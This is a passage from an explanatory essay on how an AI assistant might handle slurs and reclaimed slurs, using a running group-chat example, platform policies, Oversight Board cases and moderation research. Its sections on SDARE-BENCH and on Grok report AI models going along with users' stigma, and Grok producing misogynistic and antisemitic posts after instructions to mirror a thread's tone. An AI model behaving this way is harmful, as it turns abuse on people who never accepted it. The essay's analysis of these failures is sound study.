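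Anthropic also says Claude should ignore an operator's instructions to demean users in ways they wouldn't want. A company could tell Claude to tolerate rude banter, but not to join in by calling Marcus the f-word.

Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones by default on contested political subjects. This helps with "TERF", because most of the people it describes accept "gender-critical feminist", though some of their opponents consider that term too kind. It helps less with "cis", because people disagree about whether the word is neutral. Writing "not transgender" avoids the word in a single sentence but becomes clumsy in a medical article that needs the distinction in every paragraph.

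Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. In Tom's case, OpenAI's approach starts with working out which instructions apply, while Anthropic's leaves more to Claude's judgment about what a decent participant would write. Anthropic's approach copes better with unforeseen cases, but Marcus and Owen lose one of the main attractions of having rules, which is being able to look up the answer beforehand.

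### What do host platforms allow?

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy bans slurs, which it describes as words that create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, often because of their links to past oppression. It allows people to quote a slur to condemn it or report on it, and to use slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way". If the speaker's intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

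This is a good policy in several respects. It allows both mentions and self-directed use, so it would probably permit the four friends' whole quarrel on Facebook. It also requires clear intention, which shows that Meta would rather wrongly remove a post than wrongly leave one up when it can't tell. If guest41 posts Owen's sentence under a public recipe, Meta reserves the right to remove it.

But the policy hardly helps Tom's assistant, because it covers what Owen may post rather than what an assistant should write. Marcus is asking a friend to stop, not accusing him of breaking Meta's rules, and a friend can ask that even when the rules allow the speech. The policy also doesn't govern a private chat on WhatsApp. Meta owns WhatsApp, but it wrote these standards for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads.

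Using a host's rules to guide an assistant's own vocabulary could also go badly wrong, because a platform has reasons to tolerate speech from users that it would never want to produce itself. In January 2025, Meta cited political and religious debate when it changed the policy to let users allege that people are mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender. An assistant that took this rule for users as a model of acceptable speech could call Owen and Marcus mentally ill.

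The platform X, for example, has taken a side in a dispute over a label. In June 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that "cis" and "cisgender" were "considered slurs on this platform". He was posting about repeated, targeted harassment, so it was unclear whether the words alone broke a rule. In May 2024 TechCrunch reported that some users who tried to publish a post with either word saw a full-screen warning that X might consider it a slur. Yet X's written hateful conduct policy didn't name either word.

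In April 2023, a few weeks before Musk's announcement, the company had removed that policy's specific ban on misgendering transgender people. The people most likely to object to "cisgender" gained protection from a word, while transgender people lost some protection. Neither group had changed how it used English, so these decisions reflect the platform's ownership more than the words themselves.

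An assistant on X can still respect such a rule in what it writes, for example by saying "women who aren't transgender", which is longer but means the same thing. But if a user asks whether "cisgender" is a slur, the assistant shouldn't simply say yes. A platform can decide which words appear on its service, but not what a word means or how most people intend it. An accurate answer on any platform would be that X treats the word as a slur and many people consider it a neutral description.

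### The Arabic words case

In June 2022, Meta's Oversight Board decided a difficult case that tested the company's exception for reclaimed slurs. The Board independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts.

In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the user said they didn't condone these words, had been abused with one of them, and wanted to reclaim the words' power.

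Meta took the post down after other users reported it, then put it back when the user appealed. After another report, Meta took it down again, and restored it for good only after the case reached the company's internal experts. The Board called the removals a clear error. The post qualified for both the exception for empowering uses and the one for speech that condemns slurs or raises awareness of them.

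That caption was about as explicit as a statement of intention can be. If reviewers missed it, they would probably also miss the intention behind a joke about burnt rice. The Board worried that reviewers lacked the training and resources to avoid such mistakes. It recommended translating their internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic, since they were applying English instructions to Arabic posts.

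The Board also asked Meta to explain how it compiles, enforces and audits its slur lists, which vary by market. In particular, it asked whether a list applies to posts written in a region, posts about that region, or anything people there can see. An international chat raises the same problem. If a Moroccan writes to an Egyptian colleague in a channel run from Dublin, three lists might apply, so a company that says it follows "the local list" still has to specify which one.

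### The South African case

The Board reached the opposite result in September 2021. In May of that year, a Facebook user had posted in a public group about race and wealth in South Africa. The user argued that poverty, homelessness and landlessness among Black people had grown since 1994, and that white people still controlled most of the country's wealth. The user then attacked Black readers who thought that sharing schools and neighbourhoods with white people had made them nearly white. The user called them "a clever black", among other things, and used two slurs, one based on the n-word and the other on the k-word, which is among the most hateful words in South Africa.

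The user told the Board that the post encouraged members of a group to examine their own attitudes, and didn't encourage anyone to hate or mistreat them. The Board accepted that the post discussed important political questions, but upheld the removal because the user had chosen the most severe language available and aimed it at people. None of the exceptions applied, since the post didn't condemn the slurs and wasn't self-referential or empowering.

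The decision shows that the exception depends on what a speaker does with a word. Even if the user was Black, the post was labelling other Black people. This fits Dorn and colleagues' finding that annotators judged some in-group uses harmful when the slur was directed at someone else. But the user's defence has some merit. Members of a group have long used harsh words against each other in political argument, and "house slave" comparisons are a familiar way to accuse someone of siding with the powerful. A reader could find the post insulting and still doubt that it belonged in the same category as abuse from a white racist.

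The Board was more critical of how Meta had communicated its decision, because Meta hadn't told the user that the post broke the prohibition on slurs. It recommended that Meta tell people which specific rule they have broken, in the language they use on Facebook. A rule gives people little guidance if they don't learn which part of it they broke.

### "Gracias negrito"

The body that sets the rules may also be outside the platform. On 29 November 2020 the Uruguayan footballer Edinson Cavani scored twice as Manchester United beat Southampton. A friend congratulated him on Instagram, and Cavani replied, "Gracias negrito!" "Negrito" is a diminutive of the Spanish word for "black" and a common term of affection in Uruguay.

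The Football Association, which governs the sport in England, charged Cavani with misconduct, aggravated by a reference to colour, race or ethnic origin. He had deleted the message and apologised, and he admitted the charge. On 31 December the Association announced a three-match ban, a fine of £100,000 and compulsory education. His lack of racist intent could reduce the penalty, but it wasn't a defence, because the Association judges such words by how a reasonable observer would regard them.

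Uruguay's National Academy of Letters, which studies and advises on the country's Spanish, protested that the Association had committed a serious injustice and shown its ignorance of the language. It explained that Latin Americans often call friends and relatives by words for skin colour or weight, especially in the diminutive, whatever the person looks like. In the context of Cavani's message, the Academy said, "negrito" could only be affectionate.

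The Academy was surely right about what Cavani meant, and nobody seriously disputed it. The Association's best reply is that he was an employee of an English club writing in public, and millions of followers could see the word without knowing how people talk in Montevideo. That is a good argument for asking him to delete the message, but a much weaker one for a ban, since the friend hadn't complained and an explanation would have removed most of the misunderstanding.

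An earlier case shows that taking local usage seriously doesn't mean excusing everything. In 2011 the Association gave another Uruguayan, Luis Suárez, an eight-match ban for repeatedly calling an opponent, Patrice Evra, "negro" during an argument on the pitch. Language experts advised that the word can be friendly in Uruguay but would be offensive there too if used as Evra described. Suárez disputed Evra's account. If the commission was right to believe Evra, English and Uruguayan norms led to the same answer, so the Association didn't have to choose between them.

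The difference would matter to an assistant translating both remarks, and the English rulebook doesn't explain how to translate them. "Thanks, little black one" is a literal translation of Cavani's message but would make most English readers think he was racist. "Thanks, mate" conveys what he meant but leaves out the word people were arguing about. If someone asks for a translation because of the controversy, the assistant should give the Spanish word, its literal sense and its usual tone in Uruguay. It should do the same for Suárez's word, but add that hostility changes the tone.

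### Notice, equal treatment and accountability

The first argument for following platform rules is that people can know them in advance. Owen can read a public rule before he makes the joke, but if the assistant relies on its own sense of what is decent, he learns the rule only when the assistant objects. Written rules are also meant to treat everyone equally. Marcus gets the same protection whether he is the most popular person in the channel or joined yesterday, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whose feelings matter more.

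Accountability is perhaps the best part of the argument. Users can challenge a platform's decision, and the Instagram user who reclaimed the Arabic words eventually won. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their moderation rules, give reasons when they remove a post, and let the user complain. No comparable procedure covers a summary that an assistant writes for Tom. If the assistant writes that Owen used a homophobic slur, Owen may never see the summary, and he can appeal only to Tom.

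Platforms don't always deliver these advantages. X gave users poor notice of how it would treat "cisgender", because they had to follow its owner's posts or wait for a warning on their screen. Applying the same rules to everyone can also produce unequal results. The studies of moderation classifiers found that false positives can fall mostly on the people whom a policy on slurs is supposed to protect. And an appeal helps little if the platform takes a week to restore a joke.

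### Whose culture do the rules express?

Critics object that a global rule imposes one culture's language norms on everybody else. "Negrito" is the clearest example. Nobody in the exchange was English and the message was in Spanish, but an English body still ruled on the word. American companies run most of the large platforms, so somebody far away often decides which words people in Uruguay or Morocco may use.

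Defenders of common rules can reply that every rule for a mixed audience disappoints somebody. Leaving "negrito" alone also hurts a Black British reader who sees it without an explanation. The participants don't share a norm, so they need some way to choose, and people can at least criticize a published rule. If that reply is right, it supports a rule that accommodates both audiences, such as asking for an explanation or a deletion before punishing anyone. It doesn't show that the norm of the governing body's country should prevail.

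Regional lists are the usual compromise. They let a platform treat the k-word as severe in South Africa without searching for it as urgently everywhere else. But they depend on speakers and readers being in the same region, which is true of a local group and often false of an international workplace. They also can't settle a dispute within one community. Owen and Marcus live in the same country, speak the same language and are both gay, so any regional list would treat them identically.

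### Can anyone apply the exceptions?

The other serious objection is that platforms write sensible exceptions and then fail to apply them. Meta had the right rule for the Arabic post but still removed the post twice. Users are affected by the decisions rather than the written policy, so a rule may be worse for reclaimed speech than it looks on paper if reviewers can't recognise when its exception applies.

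One reply is that this is a reason to enforce rules better, not to abandon them. An assistant might do better than Meta's reviewers did, because it can read the caption in both languages, follow the thread and spend as long on one post as it needs. This reply is persuasive when the text contains the evidence, as it did in the Arabic case. It fails for guest41, because an assistant can't tell from the text who wrote the sentence.

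Another reply is that a platform could automatically remove only the slurs that are plainly attacks and leave the rest to the people involved. That would reduce false positives, and it suits an assistant well, since an assistant can usually reword its own sentences without deleting anyone else's. But some people, possibly including Marcus, would have to read words that a stricter rule would have removed.

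So an assistant should obey a clear prohibition that reaches it through its developer or operator, at least in its own choice of words. If the catering company bans spelling out slurs, the assistant should use asterisks in Tom's summary and, if Hannah asks, say that the company requires them. The rule still leaves most of the summary open, including whether to write "slur", "reclaimed slur" or "a joke that Marcus objected to". The company could write a more detailed rule for this channel, but to do that well it would need to know how people there already talk to each other.

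## Should the local community decide?

The people in a channel usually know better than their employer how they talk to each other. An assistant could therefore take its language norms from them, and treat jokes like Owen's as acceptable if the members do. This makes sense only if communities have different norms and the assistant can learn them without also picking up a community's worst habits.

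### How much do communities differ?

Reddit is a good place to study this question because it has over a million forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators enforce local rules on top of the site's general policies. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 busy subreddits had removed between May 2016 and March 2017.

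People don't post the same comment in 100 subreddits, so the researchers had to estimate how each subreddit's moderators would treat it. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. They ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them too. The classifiers' average F1 score on their own subreddits was 0.71, so any single prediction is a rough guess.

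| Where moderators enforce the norm | What they remove |
|---|---|
| Nearly everywhere | Racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, criticism of moderators |
| In some groups of subreddits | Mockery of a religion or nationality, hostility to immigrants, comments that only say thanks |
| In a single subreddit | School-level explanations of new discoveries, on a science forum |

A companion paper, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019), counted a norm as Reddit-wide if at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed the comments that broke it. One of its eight norms covers name-calling and telling people they are too sensitive. On most of Reddit, then, moderators might be as likely to remove a comment telling Marcus to stop being so sensitive as to remove Owen's joke.

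The method can't show whether communities differ over reclaimed slurs. The classifiers represented a comment as an average of its words and short phrases, so "I'm such a f—" and "you're such a f—" would have had similar representations. The collection also contained only comments that moderators had removed, so it would not include a joke that members of a queer forum enjoyed and the moderators left up.

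One result does hint at local variation. r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a forum for sharing posts by Black Twitter users, was one of only four subreddits with removals unusual enough to form a group of their own. A community with its own way of talking may well need its own norms, although we can't tell from the grouping whether reclaimed words had anything to do with it.

An assistant can't always look these norms up, because about half of all subreddits had no written rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that written rules rarely capture all the criteria moderators apply. Members learn the rest by reading old threads, seeing which comments people downvote, and getting told off.

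Moderation can also hide members' objections from anyone who studies the thread later. When moderators remove a comment, the replies often disappear with it, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded over a million such replies from their data. If a moderator removed Owen's joke, Marcus's complaint might disappear too.

### Can a model learn a community's norms?

A model learns more from a community's past moderation decisions than from general knowledge. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on about 8,000 comments from each of seven subreddits, labeled by whether moderators had removed them. It compared these models with GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training. The table gives the F1 scores of GPT-4o and the better of two small models at predicting removals.

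| Subreddit | GPT-4o | Small model trained on that subreddit |
|---|---|---|
| r/anime | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| r/AskHistorians | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| r/Games | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| r/AskReddit | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| r/science | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| r/politics | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| r/changemyview | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The small model did best in every community, but its lead varied a lot. GPT-4o came close on r/politics, where many removals are probably for rudeness. On r/AskHistorians, moderators remove polite answers for lacking depth, so knowing general good manners doesn't help much in predicting removals. A community's norms on reclaimed words are likely to be local in the same way.

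New communities have no past decisions to learn from, so Goyal and colleagues combined the seven specialised models, giving more weight to models from subreddits similar to the new one. They tested the combination on 30 subreddits that none of the models had seen, and the best version reached an F1 score of 0.72. Another version combined models that each specialised in one type of violation, such as incivility or spam. It reached 0.67 but performed more evenly across communities. A new forum can therefore borrow norms from similar ones, but it may inherit rules its members don't want.

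The comments in this test date from 2016 and 2017. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably interpret them better, but it still couldn't account for a norm that nobody had written down or shown it.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarises an earlier study with more encouraging results. That study used the rules of 95 subreddits, with 500 removed and 500 surviving comments from each, and judged commercial models such as GPT-4 comparable to human moderators. But human moderators are not an entirely fixed standard, because those on the same subreddit sometimes disagree about what to remove, which is the subject of *The Gray Area* (2026).

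In a harder recent test, a program must decide whether a comment breaks one of its subreddit's rules and, if so, which one. The score is the average of the program's accuracy on comments that break a rule and on comments that don't, so a program that never flags anything gets 50 out of 100. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports results for two models, Laya, which never scored above 50, and Jev-compact, whose results are below.

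| What Jev-compact received | Rule-breaking comments judged correctly | Acceptable comments judged correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the subreddit's rules | 44% | 63% | 53.6 |
| Only rules that had applied in similar past cases | 29% | 88% | 58.2 |

Past cases mainly made the model more cautious about flagging comments. It wrongly flagged about 12 of every 100 acceptable comments, down from 37, but it also handled fewer violations correctly. Larger models may do better on both measures.

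Reclaimed slurs pose an extra difficulty, because a community that permits them is asking a model to accept language it learned to reject in safety training. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested over 20 language models on policies that varied by context. The models often failed to change their judgments when the rules changed, especially where a rule departed from general safety norms. A forum could therefore clearly permit reclaimed slurs and still have its members' jokes flagged.

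### How can a community give a model its own rules?

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a model applies a community's own written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models for this purpose that anyone can download and run. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a video game forum writes a policy on posts about cheating.

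Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software library that uses the policy as the system message, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else. The library adds a short formatting instruction so that the model's reply ends with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the moderators change a sentence of the policy, the new version applies to the next post.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat this method, and that running it on every post is slow and expensive. The first limitation hardly matters to a small forum, which will never have that many examples, and the second matters less because there are few posts to check.

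Suppose Owen also belongs to a cooking forum for LGBTQ people, and its moderators give the model this policy:

> Members may use a reclaimed slur for themselves but not for anybody else. Quoting a slur to discuss or report it is fine.

The policy is short and sensible, and most members would probably understand it. It also leaves a good deal open.

| What happens on the forum | Likely decision | What the policy doesn't settle |
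|---|---|---|
| Owen calls himself the f-word for burning the rice | Safe | Whether the f-word counts as reclaimed, which Marcus might deny |
| Owen greets a friend with the word, and the friend laughs | Violation | Whether the friend's consent should matter |
| Owen writes "we f—s can't cook" | Unclear | Whether "we" is self-directed if it includes Marcus |
| A new member, guest41, posts Owen's sentence | Safe | Whether guest41 is gay |
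| Owen repeats his joke after Marcus asks him to stop | Safe | Whether an objection changes anything |

The moderators can easily close some of these gaps. For instance, they could list the words that count as reclaimed, though they would have to side with either Owen or Marcus. Other changes would create new problems. If the policy allowed slurs as greetings between friends, the model would need to know who is friends with whom. If it required speakers to belong to the group, somebody would have to find out whether guest41 is gay. And if it required Owen to stop whenever anyone objected, a single member could overrule everyone else.

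Like Meta's policy, this one is about what members post, so moderators who want an assistant to use asterisks when it quotes the joke in a summary will have to tell it to.

Moderators should test a policy like this before relying on it. They could run it on fifty old posts they have already agreed how to classify, including attacks as well as jokes. The attacks matter because adding an exception for reclaimed language can make a model more lenient in general, as Chance and Chang found with ShieldGemma. If the test included only harmless jokes, that leniency would look like success.

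### What happens when the assistant goes along with the group?

An assistant without written rules could learn a community's norms from the conversation, but it might also learn the group's prejudices. *SDARE-BENCH* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk for stigma, which means devaluing or excluding people because of a characteristic such as an illness, a disability or a criminal record.

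The researchers used 1,138 requests from a single person and 1,388 group dialogues. Every group dialogue has four speakers and eight messages, and the last message asks an AI assistant for help. Language models wrote all of them, following designs that the researchers had refined with a psychologist and an anthropologist. In a standard dialogue with stigma, one speaker expresses it, another supports that speaker, a third is the target and the fourth gently defends the target. Both sets also include conversations without stigma, for comparison.

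People usually express the stigma politely. For example, a family planning a wedding might decide that a cousin with epilepsy would be "more comfortable" at a table near the exit, and ask the assistant to word the message kindly. A reply counts as stigmatising if it produces, accepts or reinforces the stigma, so an assistant that simply drafts the message would fail by that standard.

Fong and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, without giving them guidance on handling stigma. Four experts labelled 1,392 of the replies, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. The classifier matched the experts about 91% of the time on whether a reply was stigmatising.

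| Average over eight models | Single requests | Group dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising replies | 31.0% | 69.2% |
| Replies that actively push back | 14.6% | 4.8% |
| Replies with unrealistic advice | 14.4% | 42.1% |

The models could often recognise the stigma they went along with. In a separate task, they correctly judged whether a conversation contained stigma slightly more often for group dialogues (74%) than for single requests (69%). They were less accurate at identifying the type of stigma.

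The researchers also wrote dialogues in which two more supporters of the stigma replace the target and the defender. Stigmatising replies rose to 97.5%, from 79.9% in the standard group dialogues with stigma. Nobody in these conversations disagrees with the stigma, so an assistant that follows the local norm has no reason to avoid repeating it.

Fong and colleagues' comparison does not show that adding people to a conversation doubles the stigma in a model's replies. The group dialogues are also longer, have a different structure and spread the cues across several speakers, and the researchers warn that the comparison doesn't separate these factors. Replies also varied with who was asking. Among single requests, 69.0% were stigmatising when the user expressed stigma, but only 12.8% when the user was its target. The 69.0% is not far below the 79.9% for standard group dialogues, so part of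 the overall gap between group dialogues and single requests may reflect a general tendency to side with whoever asks for help.

The benchmark measures stigma, not slurs. Fong and colleagues discarded any conversation that any of five harmful-content detectors flagged, which would have removed most slurs. The eight models it tested also don't include the leading commercial ones, which may push back more.

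The pattern is still relevant to our chat. Suppose Marcus leaves angry, and Hannah asks the assistant to help her write him a message saying he needs to lighten up. Everyone still in the chat agrees with her or has no opinion. An assistant that takes its norms from the people present would write the message, even though the one person who could have explained why the word hurts has left.

### What happened when Grok matched its users' tone?

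Matching users' tone can go wrong in public, as it did with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. In March 2025 an Indian user asked Grok to list his ten best "mutuals" (accounts that follow each other) and swore at it when it was slow to answer. It then gave him the list along with misogynistic insults in Hindi, as BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* (2025) recounts. Other users quickly began provoking it to do the same. India's technology ministry contacted X about the abusive language, according to PTI's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025).

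Grok's insults were misogynistic, and the women who read them had done nothing to provoke them. Its defenders could say that it only answered the man in his own style, since he swore first and may have enjoyed the reply, but that doesn't address the effect on those women. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits a technology policy website, told the BBC that Grok mirrors the way people talk on X because it learned from their posts. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Indian women on X had accepted this way of talking as a norm.

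A worse episode followed in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that it also praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. A few days later, xAI apologised and explained what had gone wrong. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length.

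According to xAI, an update late on 7 July mistakenly restored old instructions. The company ran tests and identified three that caused the trouble. One was for Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The last was to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

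xAI said these lines together led Grok to reinforce leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Grok prioritized fitting in with previous posts over answering responsibly or refusing to answer. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new instructions.

The explanation is convenient for xAI because it makes the cause a stray piece of code rather than a deliberate choice. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that the company had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. But the mirroring instruction is a plausible cause, and many designers might have written it with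 good intentions, since "match the tone of the conversation" sounds like ordinary tact.

The instruction also had Grok treat a thread as a community. Members of a forum develop norms over months and correct each other, but a thread on X may consist of a few strangers, and the person with the most extreme opinions may have written most of it. When Grok praised Hitler, it was taking its tone from whoever had posted before it, not following a norm that any community on X had agreed on.

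### Why let communities govern themselves?

These failures are a reason not to copy a group's tone, but communities can still have a good claim to set their own rules. Members know things that outsiders don't, for example that Owen and his friends have joked like this for years, or that "negrito" is affectionate in Montevideo. They also live with the results, unlike an American company that writes one policy for the whole world. Members lose their jokes if a rule is too strict and have to read the insults if it is too loose.

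Local rules can also suit people whose preferences conflict. If one queer forum welcomes reclaimed slurs and another bans them, Owen and Marcus can each join the one they prefer, whereas a single rule for both forums would please one of them more than the other.

This argument depends on people being able to choose whether to take part. It works well on Reddit, where leaving is easy and there are many alternatives, but badly in the catering company's Slack channel, because Marcus would miss his shifts if he stopped reading it. An employer therefore has a reason to set stricter limits on a work channel than its members would choose, even when most of them are happy with the way they talk.

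A community's consent also covers only its own members. If an online group of men agrees to use a contemptuous word for women, women had no part in that agreement. Local permission carries the most weight when the people a word refers to are well represented among those who gave it.

### Who speaks for the community?

In our chat, Owen and Hannah accept the joke, Marcus objects and Tom hasn't given an opinion. A vote would go two to one in Owen's favour, with a straight woman casting the deciding vote on an anti-gay slur. If only the gay members voted, the result would be a tie. Asking more people wouldn't necessarily settle it, since even the annotators Chance and colleagues recruited from the targeted groups agreed little about reclaimed slurs.

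Moderators can break a tie, and on Reddit they usually speak for the community in practice. But they have interests of their own. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that removing criticism of moderators was a norm nearly everywhere on Reddit, and some of the removed comments complained about particular removals or asked for more openness. A model trained on such decisions could learn to remove complaints about the rules along with violations of them. If Marcus wrote that the moderators were too relaxed about slurs, the model might remove his post.

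An assistant might instead infer a norm from the absence of complaints. This is risky, because many people keep quiet about things they dislike. Suppose two members of a ten-person channel hate a certain joke, and each has a one-in-four chance of saying so when it appears. The chance that neither speaks up is

0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

so more often than not, the assistant would see a joke that apparently bothered nobody. Repetition might bring out an objection eventually. But people who have stayed silent once may find it harder to speak up the tenth time, when everyone else seems to be laughing.

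The record becomes even more misleading when people leave. If three of the ten members leave because of the jokes, the remaining seven may all enjoy them. An assistant that then studied the channel would correctly find that all the current members like the jokes, but it couldn't know that everyone agrees only because the members who disliked them had left.

A written rule that members have discussed is better evidence of what they accept than a habit is. The discussion lets people who dislike a word object before anyone uses it against them, and the rule can be changed. The assistant could still learn from habit in small matters, such as whether a team swears or uses nicknames, where a wrong guess does little damage and is easy to correct.

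### What about newcomers and people outside?

Unwritten norms are hardest on newcomers. Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite research linking the difficulty of learning a community's norms to high drop-out rates. A gay man who joins Owen's cooking forum and immediately sees the f-word can't know that the regulars mean it kindly. He may leave without telling them why.

Some people read a community's conversations without ever joining them. Anyone can read a public subreddit, and a new employee may read a message in a company channel two years after it was sent. Owen can't write for all of these readers, and it would be unreasonable to expect a group of friends to talk as though strangers were always listening. But an assistant often does write for outside readers, because people ask it to summarise conversations they weren't part of.

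A community's permission should therefore affect how the assistant treats members' messages more than how it writes its own. If the cooking forum allows self-directed slurs, the assistant shouldn't flag Owen's joke or lecture him about it. The assistant can also use the forum's preferred name for a group, or the forum's nickname for a failed risotto. But it shouldn't start calling people the f-word because the regulars do, since the permission they give each other doesn't extend to the assistant.

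## Should the most sensitive participant decide?

Under the most-sensitive-party rule, once Marcus objects to the f-word, everyone in the chat avoids it, however many of them enjoy the joke. If the group voted instead, his friends could outvote him, and he would have to keep reading a word he has asked not to see.

The argument for the rule is that one side has much more to lose than the other. If Owen writes "Burnt the rice again, I'm such an idiot" instead, his joke is only slightly worse. If he keeps the original wording, Marcus may be reminded of the boys at his school, and the Polish experiments suggest that an overheard slur can lower a gay listener's mood even in a friendly setting. Considerate people often follow the rule without thinking about it. For example, a host who knows that one guest hates a word avoids it without asking the other guests.

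The rule also requires very little information. The assistant doesn't need to know who is gay, whether anyone has reclaimed the word, or how the group usually talks. Let p be the chance that a word will hurt somebody in the conversation, H the size of the harm and C the cost of using a substitute. Avoiding the word is better on average whenever

p × H > C

If the harm (H) would be twenty times the loss from using a substitute (C), the assistant should avoid the word whenever the chance of hurting somebody is above 5%. After Marcus objects, that chance is close to 100%, so only H and C matter. The argument therefore depends on C being small, as it is for a joke about rice.

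### When does another word cost too much?

Having to use a substitute can be a serious loss when people are describing themselves. Suppose a woman in a support group calls herself queer because she is attracted to more than one gender and finds "bisexual" inaccurate. An older gay man in the group remembers "queer" as an insult and objects. If the rule makes her stop in order to spare him a painful word, she loses the only word she thinks fits her.

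Letting the most sensitive participant decide also gives each participant a veto over what others say, whatever their reasons. Someone who thinks gay people should keep quiet about their relationships could object when Owen writes "my husband". Owen would then have to write "my friend", and the rule would have helped the objector when it should have restrained them.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who objects to any given term. A large workplace that followed the rule strictly would lose nearly every contested term, and some of the substitutes too. It could lose "idiot", for example, which was once a medical category for people with intellectual disabilities and which some disabled people object to.

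Avoiding every term that a participant objects to can leave the assistant with no acceptable term. If an autistic adult objects to "person with autism" and a parent objects to "autistic person", the assistant has to avoid both. It could try "people on the autism spectrum", but either of them might object to that too. It could also avoid the subject, but an autism support forum needs to discuss autism.

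### How did Feinberg weigh offence?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a more selective approach in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He asked when the state may forbid conduct that offends people without harming them. To show that it sometimes may, he described an imaginary bus ride on which passengers eat vomit, have sex or smash a corpse's face. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains that Feinberg compared such offence to a nuisance, like a stench or a piercing noise, that takes over people's attention in a place they can't reasonably be expected to leave.

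Feinberg decided whether an offence justifies a law by weighing how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. The first five tests below concern the offence, and the rest concern the conduct.

| Test | Owen's joke in the friends' chat |
|---|---|
| Intensity: how strong and lasting is the offence? | Fairly strong for Marcus, and the message stays on the screen |
| Extent: how many people would react this way? | One of the four, though many other gay men might |
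| Avoidability: how easily can people escape it? | Marcus can mute the chat, but he would miss everything else his friends write |
| Consent: did they accept the risk? | He joined a chat among friends, not one set up for jokes like this |
| Abnormal susceptibility: would only an unusually sensitive person mind? | No, because people commonly dislike a word that bullies have shouted at them |
| Importance to the speaker | This joke matters little, but joking freely as a gay man may matter a lot |
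| Social value | Small, though Feinberg gives free expression a value of its own |
| Alternatives | Owen can reword the joke or tell it to other friends |
| Motive | Friendly, at least until Marcus asked him to stop |

These tests wouldn't come close to justifying a law against Owen's joke. Feinberg thought most rude language shouldn't be a crime, and according to Brubaker's 1986 review of *Offense to Others*, Feinberg compared hearing an unwanted obscenity to a "mosquito bite". But friends can reasonably ask more of each other than the state can demand. Here the tests favour Marcus, because Owen has easy alternatives and Marcus can't avoid the joke without avoiding his friends.

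The setting can change the result. Marcus's objection would carry more weight in the catering company's Slack channel, which he needs to follow for work, and less in a chat he had joined called "Reclaimed and Rude", because he could have expected such language from the name.

Owen's motive can also change over time. The forum post *Subjective vs. normative offensiveness* describes Alex, who tells Billy, a keen baseball fan, that his team's pitcher played badly. Few people would blame Alex for upsetting Billy, but they might blame him more if he had already seen a similar remark upset Billy. Similarly, Owen's first joke was innocent, but repeating it the day after Marcus objected would be harder to excuse.

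### Who counts as unusually sensitive?

The discount for abnormal susceptibility conflicts with the most-sensitive-party rule. Feinberg took much of his method from the law of nuisance, where a neighbour with unusually sensitive hearing can't usually stop ordinary noise that wouldn't bother anyone else. The most-sensitive-party rule would let that neighbour decide how much noise everyone else on the street could make.

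The discount makes sense for someone who can't stand the word "moist". It is harder to apply to slurs, because whether a reaction is unusual depends on whom we compare the person with. Marcus is more sensitive to the f-word than most people who use group chats, but perhaps not more than most gay men who heard it shouted at school. A 1990 dissertation, *Offensive Conduct*, criticises the law's "standard person" for neglecting the interests of groups with particular vulnerabilities, including ones that society has created. If that is right, we should compare Marcus with people who share his experience.

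Feinberg also held that people's reasons for taking offence don't matter, as long as the offence is real, intense and widespread enough. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, disagree. They imagine a man who meets someone in a bright orange tie and complains that such ties annoy him. His annoyance may be sincere, but the wearer has done nothing wrong. An objection needs a further reason, such as a personal relationship ("it's my birthday party, and you know I hate orange"), an insult, or what they call "enforced togetherness", as when a crew is stuck in a submarine for three months.

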